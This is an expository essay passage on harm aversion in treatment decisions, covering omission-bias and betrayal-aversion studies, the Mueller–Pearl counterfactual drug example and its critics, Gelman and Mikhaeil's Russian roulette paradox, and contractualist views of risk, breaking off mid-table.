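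The same studies suggest that harm aversion is not a stable number. If the two risks are independent, a vaccine that kills s children in 10,000 prevents about 10 deaths and causes about s, so a parent with a limit of s has 1 + λ = 10/s. A limit of 5.5 gives a λ of about 0.8, and a parent who accepts no vaccine deaths has no finite λ. The 40 students answered the question the other way round, by saying how many flu deaths it would take before they vaccinated:

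| Vaccine deaths per 100,000 | Average flu deaths required per 100,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,584 | 258 |
| 100 | 4,316 | 43 |
| 1,000 | 10,693 | 11 |

These averages imply a λ of more than 250 in the first row and about 10 in the last. A few extreme answers could have pulled the averages up. Even so, a single exchange rate seems unlikely to explain a ratio that falls from 258 to 11. Ritov and Baron think some people follow an absolute rule against causing a death, and a harm penalty with a finite λ can't represent such a rule.

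### Air bags and betrayal

Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff introduced the study of betrayal aversion in 2003 with a choice between two cars, described in *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task* (Aimone, Ball and King-Casas, 2015). The cars are identical except for their air bags. With the first air bag, the risk of dying in a serious accident is 2 percent. With the second, it is 1 percent, plus a 0.01 percent risk that the force of the bag opening kills someone who would otherwise have survived.

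Choosing the first car means accepting 99 more deaths per 10,000 serious accidents to avoid one death from the air bag. If we take the first car as the baseline and assume that the second does no other harm, B is 100 and H is 1 per 10,000, so only a λ above 99 could justify that choice. Koehler and Gershoff (2011), in *Safety First?*, nevertheless report that people tend to give up overall protection to avoid very small risks like this one.

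Both cars have air bags, so the car experiment doesn't compare acting with doing nothing. But it can't separate betrayal from counterfactual harm, because the air bags that add the extra risk are trusted protectors and also kill people who would have lived. The five studies of 2011 do a little better. Betrayal aversion fell when the product's betrayal was an omission rather than an action, when people chose for someone else, and when they saw a picture of the risks. The last result suggests that some of the aversion comes from misjudging a tiny risk, though *Betrayal aversion is reasonable* (Koehler and Gershoff, 2005) defends the attitude itself against the legal scholar Cass Sunstein.

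*Vaccine Hesitancy and Betrayal Aversion* (2022), a preregistered survey experiment with 888 US residents, found that over a third of participants were betrayal-averse. This reduced vaccine acceptance by 8 to 26 percent.

Aimone and colleagues isolated the effect of betrayal in an experiment with money rather than deaths. Each of their 56 students could keep $10 or trust a stranger, who would either share fairly or take advantage. In a second game, a random device replaced the stranger's decision, with the same payoffs and the same probability of a fair split. The possible losses compared with keeping the $10 were also the same, so neither outcome statistics nor H can distinguish the games. About 45 percent of the students demanded better odds from a person than from the device, but 32 percent demanded better odds from the device, and the average difference was only four percentage points.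 Betrayal clearly matters to some people independently of harm. It is less clear whether an air bag, which has no intentions, can betray anyone in the same sense.

### Objections and replications

Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, dispute that these studies show any general bias towards inaction. They argue that people try to avoid regret, which can lead them either to vaccinate or not to. They also doubt that subjects can make the complicated trade-offs between probabilities and outcomes that Ritov and Baron's method requires. When they asked people to rate the seriousness of symptoms instead, 60 percent rated disease symptoms and vaccine side effects as equally serious, and only 8 percent rated the side effects as worse.

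In a larger test of the same idea, *No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall* (Jiménez, Mesoudi and Tehrani, 2020) asked 202 women to imagine a one-year-old with either vaccine side effects or the disease, and to rate the severity of 24 symptoms. The cause made no difference to the women's ratings or to how well they remembered the symptoms. An earlier study by Brown and colleagues had found a difference in severity ratings for 9 of 13 symptoms.

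Neither rating study refutes the vaccination experiments. A parent can think a fever is equally bad whatever caused it, and still object more to causing it themselves. The pilot subjects who explained their answers to Ritov and Baron often talked about responsibility. A later study of parents, *When taking action means accepting responsibility*, linked omission bias to reluctance to vaccinate through the blame parents expected to feel for side effects. The moral judgement has also been replicated. According to FORRT's *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, a record of replication attempts, Jamison and colleagues repeated one of the original experiments in 2020 with 313 people, who judged harm by action more immoral than harm by omission.

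Knowing how the rejected option would have turned out may matter most for regret, though doctors rarely have that knowledge. Ritov and Baron (1995) found in *Outcome Knowledge, Regret, and Omission Bias* that people considering a scenario about production processes preferred a change to leaving things alone, but judged the change worse once the decision maker learned that the rejected option would have turned out better.

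### What doctors do

Ritov and Baron summarise a study in which Spranca, Minsk and Baron offered subjects a treatment with a 15 percent risk of death for a disease that kills 20 percent of untreated patients. In 13 percent of cases, subjects refused the treatment because they didn't want to be responsible for causing deaths. They did so about as often when they imagined being the patient as when they imagined being a physician or a public-health official, which complicates the idea that only the person causing the harm minds it. However, 13 percent is far from a systematic preference for refusing treatment when refusal leads to more deaths.

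*Omission bias and decision making in pulmonary and critical care medicine* reports a 2005 survey sent to 500 lung specialists, of whom 125 replied. Each doctor received one of two versions of some case descriptions, and in one version the worse choice was to leave things as they were. For a suspected blood clot in the lung, 71 percent of doctors given that version made the worse choice, compared with 53 percent of those given the other. For septic shock, the shares were 50 and 29 percent. A third case, about tube feeding, showed no significant difference.

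Those doctors did lean towards inaction, but inaction always meant keeping the status quo, so we can't tell which of the two they preferred. They also weren't choosing between a drug that fails and a drug that kills. There is even less research on emergency care outside hospitals. The review *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* found three articles that reported omission bias, one of them a report on a single patient.

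There are even reasons to expect doctors to care less about caused harm than lay people do. Ritov and Baron mention earlier work in which people in positions of responsibility favoured action, and Koehler and Gershoff found less betrayal aversion in people choosing for others. So doctors may well systematically favour treatment 1 when the recovery rates tie, but these experiments don't establish that they do.

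### "First, do no harm"

Writers who want a positive λ often appeal to the maxim "first, do no harm" instead of experiments. Mikhaeil (2026), in *The Application Matters*, argues that the maxim can't justify a positive λ. The phrase doesn't appear in the Hippocratic Oath or elsewhere in the Hippocratic writings. Cedric Smith traced it in 2005 to Thomas Sydenham, a seventeenth-century English physician. Louis Lasagna, an American physician who helped rethink the oath, objected that obeying the maxim literally would deny everyone important treatment, because only inert remedies are certain to do no harm. He wanted doctors to balance possible gains against possible harms.

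Statisticians who use the maxim also interpret it loosely, as a call for unequal weights, meaning a positive λ (Bordley 2009; Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang 2023). Lasagna's objection doesn't apply to this version, because with a finite λ a doctor can still prescribe a drug that saves enough patients for each one it kills. The objection does apply to the view of the 23 percent of students who would tolerate no vaccine deaths.

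Mikhaeil replies that if we don't take the maxim literally, we need a tradition for interpreting it, and this reading has none. A better starting point is the Hippocratic text *Epidemics I*, which tells physicians "to help, or at least to do no harm" and calls them servants of their art. Drawing on the medical ethicists Edmund Pellegrino and Lynn Jansen, Mikhaeil takes this as a commitment about a physician's character and conduct towards each patient. The physician tries to help the patient as a whole person but refuses to damage the patient's medical well-being. Patients must also help weigh the risks and benefits according to their own values. On this view, the maxim isn't a term in a utility function, and statisticians would do more good by estimating risks accurately and reducing unequal access to care.

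Koch and co-authors defended unequal weights in an earlier exchange about a Russian roulette example. They argue that a utility function represents the decision maker's own preferences, so a physician may reasonably stick to standard care and forgo some expected benefit to avoid harming patients who would otherwise have done well. This argument permits a nonzero λ but doesn't show that medical ethics requires one. It also doesn't settle whose preferences count. If patients decide, a patient who cares only about surviving should get a λ of zero, and one who particularly wants to avoid dying from the treatment can ask for more caution.

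The maxim "do no harm" may not concern counterfactual harm. *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, a paper on moral dilemmas, notes that people often interpret "do" as requiring action or direct causation. On that interpretation, a vaccine that kills only children who would have died anyway would break the rule because it directly causes deaths, although its H is zero.

Mikhaeil's reading is also incomplete, because a government that requires a vaccine for everyone can't settle the trade-off separately with each patient and has to give deaths from side effects some weight. Ritov and Baron argue for equal weight. Suppose that acting kills five people and not acting lets ten die, all picked at random from the same population. Everyone is then twice as likely to die if the government does nothing, so everyone would prefer it to act. Officials might regret the five deaths more, but Ritov and Baron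 call it a kind of selfishness to let that decide, because it puts the officials' feelings ahead of other people's lives. The argument assumes that people care only about surviving and that the risks are the same for everyone. If the side effects fell mainly on children with little to fear from the disease, their parents would have good reason to object, even if fewer children died overall.

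## A drug with the same average effect in men and women

Ritov and Baron could simply tell their students that a vaccine killed only children who would have died anyway. Doctors have to learn this sort of thing from data, and a trial alone can't tell them. Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, argue that doctors can sometimes work it out by adding a survey of people who decided for themselves whether to take the drug. (Judea Pearl is the computer scientist behind much of the theory of structural causal models.)

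They begin with a trial in which 10 percent of patients die with the drug and 10 percent die without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may save 10 percent of patients and kill another 10 percent. If everyone in the survey survives, whether they took the drug or refused it, the drug must have some effect, because otherwise 10 percent of them would have died. If instead everyone who took the drug died and everyone who refused it survived, the drug saves no one. A patient whom the drug saves would live with it and die without it, but nobody in the survey lived after taking it or died after refusing it. Since the death rates in the trial are equal, the drug kills no one either.

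Mueller and Pearl think a patient should care whether a drug with zero average effect on survival does nothing to anyone's survival or saves some people and kills others. If the drug also relieves pain, everybody would want the version that is otherwise inert. The version that saves some and kills others would scare off people with mild pain and might attract people whose suffering had become unbearable. But a patient with no clue how they would respond has a 90 percent chance of surviving with or without either version, so taking the drug for pain relief doesn't lower their chance of survival. The difference matters only to patients who have such a clue, or who mind dying from the drug more than dying of the disease.

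### One trial result, two surveys

Their main example, also invented, uses the 49 and 21 percent survival rates that Watson and Beckers discuss. The trial and the survey cover both sexes:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| **Trial: survived with the drug** | 489 of 1,000 | 490 of 1,000 |
| **Trial: survived without it** | 210 of 1,000 | 210 of 1,000 |
| **Survey: survived after taking it** | 378 of 1,400 (27%) | 980 of 1,400 (70%) |
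| **Survey: survived after refusing it** | 420 of 600 (70%) | 420 of 600 (70%) |

In the trial, the results for men and women are nearly identical, and H could be anywhere from 0 to 0.21 for either sex. Mueller and Pearl put both sets of data into formulas that Jin Tian and Pearl published in 2000. They find that the drug saves 27.9 percent of women and harms none, while it saves 49 percent of men and kills 21 percent.

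Counting gives the same answers. In the survey, 1,400 of 2,000 men, or 70 percent, survived. Based on the trial, only 49 percent would have survived if all of them had taken the drug. So at least 21 in every 100 men survived when they could choose but would have died if they had taken the drug. These men must have refused it and survived without it, which means H is at least 0.21. The trial results also limit H to at most 0.21, so H is exactly 0.21.

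Any woman in the survey whom the drug would save must have either taken it and survived or refused it and died. These two groups made up 18.9 and 9 of every 100 women, so the drug saves at most 27.9 per 100. In the trial, the drug raised the number of women who survived by the same 27.9 per 100. If it killed any women, it would have to save more than 27.9 per 100 to produce that gain, so it kills none.

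Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should take the drug without hesitation, but that a man's 21 percent chance of dying because of it is "a serious cause for concern". They also object to how trialists calculate the number needed to treat, which is how many patients must get a drug to prevent one death. The usual calculation for the men is 1/0.28, or about 3.6. Mueller and Pearl would instead divide 1 by the share of men whom the drug saves, which gives 1/0.49, or about 2. Their figure fits the word "prevent" better, but someone who wants to know how many more men will be alive needs the usual one, because treating 100 men saves 49 and kills 21, leaving 28 more alive.

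### The men who would refuse

These calculations assume what Mueller and Pearl call consistency, that a person who chooses the drug would have had the same outcome if a trial had assigned it to them. They also assume that the trial and the survey cover the same population. Given both assumptions, each survival rate in the trial is a weighted average over people who would take the drug and people who would refuse it. For the men on the drug,

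0.49 = 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × (survival of refusers with the drug)

The first term is already 0.49, so no refuser survives with the drug. Without the drug,

0.21 = 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.7 × (survival of takers without the drug)

and here too the first term uses up the whole total. Doing the same for women gives this table:

| Group | Share of that sex | Survive with the drug | Survive without it |
|---|---|---|---|
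| **Men who would take it** | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| **Men who would refuse it** | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| **Women who would take it** | 70% | 27% | 0% |
| **Women who would refuse it** | 30% | 100% | 70% |

Out of 100 men, 70 would take the drug. It saves 49 of them, and the other 21 die either way. It would kill 21 of the 30 who would refuse it, and the other 9 die either way.

Aaron Sarvet and Mats Stensrud centre their reply, the *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, on this table. They say Mueller and Pearl compared the two approaches unevenly, using the survey only in the counterfactual analysis. The survey records which treatment each person intended to get, an ordinary patient characteristic like age. The drug raises the risk of death by 70 percentage points among men who would refuse it and lowers the risk by the same amount among men who would take it. An interventional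 measure therefore reveals the harm when applied to the right subgroup, and it also shows which men are in danger, which the figure of 21 percent doesn't.

Mueller and Pearl hope that researchers will find a marker, such as a gene, for the men whom the drug would kill. If doctors kept the drug from those men, it would cure 62 percent of the rest, and 70 percent of all men would survive. The same percentage of men survived in the survey, where they chose for themselves. Their own choice works as well as the marker would because every man whom the drug would kill refuses it.

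The warning about a 21 percent risk is also misleading for a man who already knows whether he would take the drug. His risk of dying because of the drug is zero if he was going to take it and 70 percent if he wasn't. If the warning deterred men who had been going to take the drug, they would miss the only treatment that can save them. Men's choices would also become a worse guide to how the drug would affect them. Sarvet and Stensrud have to assume that intentions and outcomes are related in the same way at the time of the decision as they were in the study, and publicity about the drug could easily change that.

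Only 39.9 percent of the women in the survey survived, but 48.9 percent would have survived if all of them had taken the drug, because the women who refused it would have done better with it. So the right advice is for women to take the drug whatever they feel about it, and for men to follow their own inclination. This advice follows from comparing survival rates within groups, without considering response types.

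### When the two approaches agree

Sarvet and Stensrud prove a general result for choices with two treatments and two outcomes. It concerns the sharp lower bound on H, which is the highest lower limit that the data can justify. With trial data alone, this bound is above zero exactly when average survival is lower with the treatment than without it. With a trial and a survey together, it is above zero exactly when survival is lower with the treatment in at least one of the two intention groups, takers or refusers. The result needs these assumptions, which can also hold separately within groups such as men and women:

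- People who get a treatment have, on average, the outcomes they would have had if somebody had assigned it to them.
- The trial assigns treatments at random.
- Outside the trial, everyone gets the treatment they intend to get.
- People inside and outside the trial have the same mix of potential outcomes and intentions.

The proof takes several steps, but the reason is fairly simple. Letting people choose and treating everyone differ only in what happens to refusers. The gap of 21 points between the men's 70 percent and 49 percent is therefore the refusers' loss of 70 points multiplied by their 30 percent share. Call this loss r, and call the takers' loss t, again as a share of the whole population and with a minus sign for a gain. Some algebra turns Tian and Pearl's lower limit on H into the largest of these four numbers:

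0, r, t, r + t

For men, r is 0.21 and t is −0.49, so the lower limit is 0.21. For women, r is −0.09 and t is −0.189, so the lower limit is zero, because the largest of the four values can be above zero only if r or t is. The upper limit can be split up in the same way, so Tian and Pearl's formulas give the same range as computing Kallus's limits separately for takers and refusers and averaging them.

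Sarvet and Stensrud infer that counterfactual logic is unnecessary for determining harm. This is right if the question is whether the data prove that the drug harms somebody. But a harm-penalised rule depends on how many people the drug harms, which the theorem doesn't cover. In the trial without the survey, neither approach detects harm in men, and a doctor who compares survival rates will treat them. A doctor with a harm aversion λ of 2 still can't decide, because the range for H is too wide.

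Sarvet and Stensrud explained the problem in their original article, using a condition called gain equality. A trial can settle which treatment is better if the gains in utility from treating one harmed person and one responder add up to the same total as the gains from treating one always survivor and one never survivor. Under the harm penalty, the gain is −(1 + λ) for a harmed person, 1 for a responder, and 0 for the other two types. The totals are −λ and 0, so any positive λ breaks the condition. Their claim in the *Rejoinder* that supporters and opponents of counterfactuals "will make equivalent decisions in uncontroversial settings" does not cover any rule that gives harm extra weight.

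The men's case doesn't help in choosing between such rules, though. Once a doctor knows what a man intended, either the drug can't kill him or it can't save him, so the right decision is the same at every λ. Sarvet and Stensrud prove more generally that whenever the combined data determine a positive H exactly, each intention group contains either no one whom the treatment would harm or no one whom it would save.

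Such data will be rare. Dawid and Senn (2023) showed in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* that exact figures require at least one of the options to give everyone the same outcome in each intention group. Mueller and Pearl's numbers are at the limit of what is possible. If one fewer man had survived on the drug in the trial, the survival rate on the drug among men who refused it would have had to be negative. If one more woman had survived on it, the rate among women who refused it would have had to be above 100 percent.

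Less extreme survey figures leave a much wider range of possible values for H. Suppose, in a variation that isn't in the papers, that 55 percent of the men who take the drug survive and 40 percent of those who refuse it do, with the same trial results as before. Then takers have a survival rate of 55 percent with the drug and about 13 percent without it, and refusers have 35 percent with it and 40 percent without. H could be anything from 0.015 to 0.21, so the survey hardly narrows the range. But doctors can still tell from it that they should treat the takers and not the refusers. A harm-averse doctor would agree about the refusers at any λ, and about the takers at any λ up to about 3.3.

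### Dawid and Senn's critique

Dawid and Senn, both statisticians, call Mueller and Pearl's approach "dangerously misguided". They want doctors to keep using ordinary decision theory, which compares the expected outcomes of each treatment for patients like the one being treated. Their first objection, a familiar one, is that nobody can observe a response type.

The objection has little force against the men's figures, because no refuser survives with the drug and so there is no second outcome to guess. Even if whether an untreated man lives is a matter of chance, each refuser loses on average a 70 percent chance of survival by taking the drug, and the total is still 21 per 100 men. The objection is much stronger in the variation with a wide range for H. There a decision rule has to handle uncertainty about H that more data of the same kind would not resolve. Sarvet and Stensrud point out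 that different ways of handling it (assuming the worst, minimising the largest possible regret, or spreading probabilities over the range) can lead to different treatments.

Dawid and Senn also warn that a rule of this sort can lead to avoidable deaths. With a weight of 3 on harm, the rule would leave the men untreated, and 21 percent of them would recover instead of 49 percent. (The passage swaps the figures for benefit and harm, but correcting them doesn't change the result.) Because H is at its upper limit for the men, any λ above about 1.33 has this effect. The warning applies to doctors who add a harm penalty and ignore what each man would have chosen. For men, Mueller and Pearl propose weighing the risk and looking for a marker, and someone could accept both proposals with λ at zero.

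It may also be wrong to combine the survey and trial data. Men in the survey had a 70 percent survival rate with or without the drug, while men in the trial had a rate of 49 percent with it and 21 percent without it. Sampling error can't explain this, since the gap between 70 and 49 has a standard error of only about two percentage points. Sicker men in the trial could explain it, and then the drug might never have killed anyone. Mueller and Pearl say that trialists needn't worry about bias in the survey, because the method makes no modelling assumptions about it and even benefits when people's choices are related to their health. This addresses bias from how people chose whether to take the drug, but not the possibility that the trial recruited different people. In a footnote, Mueller and Pearl accept that recruitment rules and placebo effects are serious problems, and say that combining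 the two kinds of study would then require more elaborate methods.

In *Personalized Decision Making under Concurrent-Controlled RCT Data*, Mueller and Pearl (2023) offer a partial answer. Citing Senn, they accept that trialists often trust only the difference between a trial's two arms, because selection and placebo effects may distort both survival rates but cancel out in the difference. They show that this difference can still be informative when combined with a survey. Suppose a trial finds a difference of 50 percentage points. From that alone, the share who benefit could be anything from 50 to 75 percent, with up to 25 percent harmed. If a survey also finds that half of people take the treatment, and that the recovery rate is 50 percent both among those who take it and among those who don't, then the treatment benefits exactly half the population and harms nobody.

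They don't apply the new limits to the men and women, but it's easy to do. The women's result still holds, because the argument for it used only the difference of 27.9 points. For the men, the drug can save at most the 49 per 100 who took it and survived plus the nine who refused it and died, which is 58. Subtracting the average gain of 28 leaves 30, so H can be at most 0.30. The lower limit falls to zero. For instance, 70 percent of men might survive with the drug and 42 percent without it, with no man harmed. So the evidence that the drug kills men depends entirely on the trial's separate survival rates, which many trialists don't trust.

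Mueller and Pearl also defend counterfactual reasoning itself. Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, had already objected that a framework without counterfactuals, of the kind Dawid prefers, excludes questions such as personalised decision making. In a commentary quoted in the *Rejoinder*, Mueller and Pearl compare counterfactuals to imaginary numbers, which help engineers calculate real quantities. The comparison fits the men's case quite well, because thinking about who would otherwise have lived is a good way to notice that the survey matters, even though the finding can then be stated without counterfactuals.

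### Patients who can't choose

The case would be a better test of whether people care about response types if doctors couldn't find out what a patient would have chosen. In another variation that isn't in the papers, a man and a woman with the disease arrive at a hospital unconscious. Each has a 49 percent chance of surviving with the drug and a 21 percent chance without it. The drug can't kill the woman, but there is a 21 percent chance that the man would live without it but be killed by it. A doctor who compares survival rates treats both, while a doctor with λ = 2 treats only the woman. For every 100 men like him, leaving them untreated results in 28 more deaths.

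Most people would probably want the doctor to treat both. Some may feel more uneasy about treating the man. His chances are the same as the woman's, so the unease must come from his possible response types or from the thought of causing his death. Mueller and Pearl's data give no reason to feel this unease or to let it change the treatment, but they do give the doctor a good reason to ask the man's family whether he would have taken the drug. If the families always knew, asking would raise men's survival from 49 to 70 percent. Asking about the woman would be pointless, because she should get the drug whatever the answer is.

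## Russian roulette and the snakebite antidote

In Mueller and Pearl's example, a man's choice showed how he would respond to the drug. Sometimes a person has no fixed response to discover, because chance determines the outcome at the moment of action. In *Russian roulette*, Gelman and Mikhaeil (2025) use such a case to argue that a rule against harm leads to absurd advice if it treats luck as a trait of the person.

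### Six chambers or seven

A player has to fire a revolver at himself once. It has six chambers and one bullet. Someone offers him a revolver with seven chambers and one bullet instead. Switching lowers his risk of death from 1/6 to 1/7, and it's hard to imagine anyone refusing.

If his outcomes with the two guns are independent, the chance that he would live with the first gun and die with the second is 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42. The chance that he would die with the first and live with the second is 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42. The last column of the table shows a variant that isn't in the paper, where the second gun also has six chambers.

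| Response type | Six chambers to seven, per 42 players | Six chambers to another six, per 36 players |
|---|---|---|
| **Lives with either gun** | 30 | 25 |
| **Saved by the switch** | 6 | 5 |
| **Killed by the switch** | 5 | 5 |
| **Dies with either gun** | 1 | 1 |

Gelman and Mikhaeil apply a rule that gives half a point for each person saved and subtracts one point for each person killed. The switch scores (3 − 5)/42, or −1/21, so under this rule the player should keep the more dangerous six-chamber gun. This is the harm-penalised rule with a harm aversion λ of 1, under which a switch has to save more than two people for each one it kills. Switching to the seven-chamber gun saves only 1.2 people per person killed, so any λ above 0.2 gives the same result. At λ = 1, the player should switch only to a gun with at least twelve chambers.

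In the variant with two identical guns, switching makes no difference that a player could care about. Under the rule, switching still counts as five killings and five rescues, so it is worse than keeping the original gun at every positive λ. If the player had started with the other gun, keeping that one would have been better under the same rule.

The paradox depends on treating the current gun as the baseline action. If not playing were the baseline, everyone would live under it, and H would be 1/6 for the six-chamber gun and 1/7 for the seven-chamber gun. The safer gun would then score better at every λ. Richens and colleagues could avoid the paradox this way, because they let whoever is asking about harm choose the baseline. But Gelman and Mikhaeil are criticising rules that deliberately favour the status quo, and the baseline for those rules has to be the current gun.

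The count of five killings also depends on a claim about how the other gun would have fired, and there may be no fact about that. In Gelman's *A counterexample to the potential outcomes model for causal inference* (2021), the biostatistician Andrew Vickers gives a simpler case. Everyone tosses two coins, and anyone who gets a head dies. Taking one coin away lowers the risk of death from 75 to 50 percent, but there are no hidden types of people who would or wouldn't respond to losing a coin.

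We can still calculate H for the coins, but the answer depends on how we imagine the remaining coin landing with and without the other one. If it would land the same way in both situations, removing the other coin saves 25 people in 100 and kills nobody. If its results in the two situations would be independent, removing the other coin saves 37.5 and kills 12.5. Nothing about the coins or the people makes either answer correct. H may have no value when responses are due to chance, whereas with fixed responses it has a value that nobody can observe directly.

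### Antidotes that fail in different people

Gelman and Mikhaeil then keep the same probabilities of death but change their cause. A certain snakebite is always fatal without treatment. The current antidote works perfectly except in the one-sixth of the population with a particular genetic condition. A new antidote works perfectly except in the one-seventh with a different condition. The two conditions are independent, and everyone must receive the same antidote.

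The table for roulette also describes these patients. Of every 42, one has both conditions and dies with either antidote. Switching antidotes saves the six who have only the first condition but kills the five who have only the second, so average deaths fall from seven to six.

Here it seems natural to say that the switch harms five people, because something about each of them made the current antidote work and makes the new one fail. Gelman and Mikhaeil think someone could reasonably apply the unequal weights in this case, although the same weights are absurd in roulette. The title of their paper's 2024 version made a stronger claim, that one could have fixed responses or unequal weights "but not both".

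The snakebite case is in some ways a better test of harm intuitions than the two treatments with the same recovery rate. Everyone who dies is killed by the snake's venom, and the doctor gives an antidote either way. A reluctance to switch therefore can't come from a dislike of deaths caused by drugs, or from a preference for doing nothing. What remains is that the switch takes an effective treatment away from people who now have one. (Compared with no antidote, neither antidote harms anyone, because all the patients would have died.)

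But the reluctance doesn't fit every version of the case. Gelman and Mikhaeil say that choosing for everybody is equivalent to choosing for one patient whose genes are unknown. That patient has a 1/6 risk of death with the current antidote and a 1/7 risk with the new one, the same odds as the player with the two guns. If he wants to live, he should ask for the new antidote, and a doctor who refused because of a 5/42 chance of harming him would leave him with the higher risk of death.

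In the third version, a company is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6. If it intervenes, it will instead lose every customer whose number is divisible by 7. In any run of 42 consecutive numbers, seven are divisible by 6, six by 7, and one by both, so the proportions are again the same.

Each customer's response is as fixed as a gene, and the company could identify the affected customers from its records. Even so, Gelman and Mikhaeil think it could make sense to treat the losses as random, because the people in the different groups don't differ in any relevant way. They conclude that whether to treat responses as fixed or random depends partly on why one cares about harm.

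The example is less persuasive about harm to people because the loss falls on the company and the customers may be glad to leave. In a version that isn't in the paper, a poison will kill everyone whose number is divisible by 6, and the only change officials can make is to have it kill everyone whose number is divisible by 7 instead. The numbers are still arbitrary, but someone who dies only because of the change has much the same grievance as a patient with the second genetic condition.

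### Averaging first and comparing afterwards

Counting only deaths and survivals would resolve the roulette paradox, but Gelman and Mikhaeil call this too easy, because it drops the extra concern about harm that motivated the rule. They propose averaging over whatever is left to chance before comparing the options, rather than after. This gives each person a probability of survival under each option, and a fall in that probability counts twice as much as a rise.

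In Russian roulette, the switch raises every player's survival probability from 5/6 to 6/7. No player counts as harmed, and the switch scores half of the 1/42 gain, or 1/84. In the snakebite case, a patient's genes determine whether each antidote is certain to save them or certain to fail. Switching antidotes takes five patients in 42 from certain survival to certain death, and the score is still −1/21.

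Statisticians usually rule out chance responses as part of the stable unit treatment value assumption. Gelman and Mikhaeil drop that part of it. In a talk that Gelman praised in a 2026 blog post, the epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman also argues that real outcomes are subject to chance.

Most medical cases fall between roulette and snakebite. Gelman and Mikhaeil give the example of headaches, where the usual treatment never works for migraines and works with some probability for other headaches. In an invented example, 20 of 100 patients have migraines. A new drug works for half of them but lowers the success rate for the other 80 patients from 60 to 50 percent. Averaging within each type, ten more migraine patients recover and eight fewer of the others do. The rule scores this 5 − 8 = −3 and rejects the new drug, although total recoveries would rise from 48 to 50.

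Harm calculated this way is very close to the interventional measure. It is the fall in the average result within a group of similar people, which Sarvet and Stensrud would also call harm if doctors could describe the group. Gelman and Mikhaeil differ only in also allowing groups that nobody can yet detect, and a trial still can't show how large the losses in those groups are.

*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) defends the original rule, argues that such rules are formally consistent, and criticises the remedy. Koch and colleagues point out that the remedy doesn't require chance responses, because one can average over a population of people with fixed responses the same way and get the same survival rates. So the remedy's result comes entirely from the decision to average first, and the facts about chance don't force anyone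 to make that decision. Gelman and Mikhaeil would probably accept this. They say that "do no harm" depends on what one counts as harm, and that choosing between fixed and chance responses makes that judgement explicit.

Koch and colleagues also show that a rule written for deaths and survivals doesn't determine what to do with probabilities. Write y₀ and y₁ for survival with the current gun and the new one, with 1 for living and 0 for dying. One can write the rule as half a point if y₁ is greater than y₀ and minus one point if it is smaller, or as

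0.5(1 − y₀)y₁ − y₀(1 − y₁)

The two versions always agree when each y is 0 or 1, but they disagree for the probabilities 5/6 and 6/7. The first gives 0.5, which favours the switch, and the second gives −1/21, which counts against it. Gelman and Mikhaeil use a third formula, half of the rise in probability, which also extends the same four payoffs.

This objection has some force against anyone who starts with only a table of payoffs, but less against Gelman and Mikhaeil, who say which formula they use. Using the product formula also amounts to assuming that the outcomes with the two guns are independent, so it brings back the imaginary killings that the remedy was supposed to remove.

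They also object that the remedy removes the asymmetry it was meant to preserve. Once each option has a single survival probability, the rule favours the option with the higher one, as would someone who only counts survivors. This is true in roulette, where everyone has the same chances. In the headache example, however, the unequal weights still change the decision, because some patients gain and others lose, and the doctor has to choose one drug for all of them. If she could tell the two types of patient apart, she would give each type the drug that works better for them, and the weights would again make no difference.

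In a 2026 blog post about an earlier version of the paper by Koch and colleagues, Gelman says that he doesn't see the appeal of utility functions based on counterfactuals.

### The same numbers in a bail hearing

Koch and colleagues also deny that the rule's advice is always absurd. They imagine a judge who can release an arrested person or impose cash bail, which may mean detention before trial. Of the people released, 5/6 avoid rearrest for a new crime, compared with 6/7 of those given bail. If the outcomes under the two choices are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for 14 percent of people and causes one for 12 percent. They think a judge who worries more about harm from the state's coercion than about the crimes it prevents might reasonably choose release, even though the same kind of preference would be silly in roulette.

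Most people would probably agree about the judge, but bail imposes a burden that the roulette example lacks. It takes money or liberty even from the 30 people in 42 who would avoid rearrest either way, and a fall of 2.4 percentage points in rearrests is small by comparison. Koch and colleagues mention elsewhere in the same discussion that an ordinary utility function with a penalty for acting can also favour the option with the worse outcomes. A judge with such a function could choose release without considering what would have happened to anyone otherwise.

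We can test the intuition about harm separately by imagining that the judge can switch from a supervision programme with a rearrest rate of 1/6 to one with a rate of 1/7 that costs the same and is equally intrusive. It's hard to see why the judge should keep the first programme if the rates depend mostly on luck, but there is more reason to hesitate if the second reliably pushes a certain kind of person into crime. The difference between the roulette and snakebite cases therefore also arises in a courtroom.

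### A death that someone is certain to suffer

Moral philosophers have had a parallel dispute about victims whose fate is settled but unknown. It mostly concerns T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is permissible only if it follows from a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare individual complaints instead of adding them up. In Scanlon's example, a technician is getting painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room, and rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. The viewers' small complaints don't outweigh his, however many viewers there are.

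Contractualists disagree about how risk affects a person's complaint against an act. On an ex ante view, the complaint depends on the person's prospects before the act, so a tiny chance of death gives them a tiny complaint. On an ex post view, it depends on the eventual outcome, so whoever turns out to be the victim has a full complaint.

Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, discusses the difference using a sequence of cases by the philosopher Michael Otsuka. In these cases, a comet is bringing a deadly pathogen to the United States. The government can stop it either in a way that causes Bob Johnson, a Florida resident, to lose a leg or in a way that endangers the 40 million people of California. The last case in the table is Steuwer's own.

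| Case | What happens in California | Chance that anyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| **Dust** | Dust kills the one resident with a certain genetic predisposition | 100% |
| **Wheel** | A giant roulette wheel, governed by pure chance, kills one resident | 100% |
| **Guns** | A separate gun is aimed at each resident, with a 1 in 40 million chance of firing | 63% |
| **Gas** | A gas has a 1 in 40 million chance of killing every resident | 1 in 40 million |

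The expected number of deaths is one in every case, and as far as anyone can tell, each resident's risk is 1 in 40 million. Dust resembles the snakebite case, because genes determine who dies, and Wheel resembles roulette. Here is how three views compare them:

| View | Whose complaint counts | Dust | Wheel |
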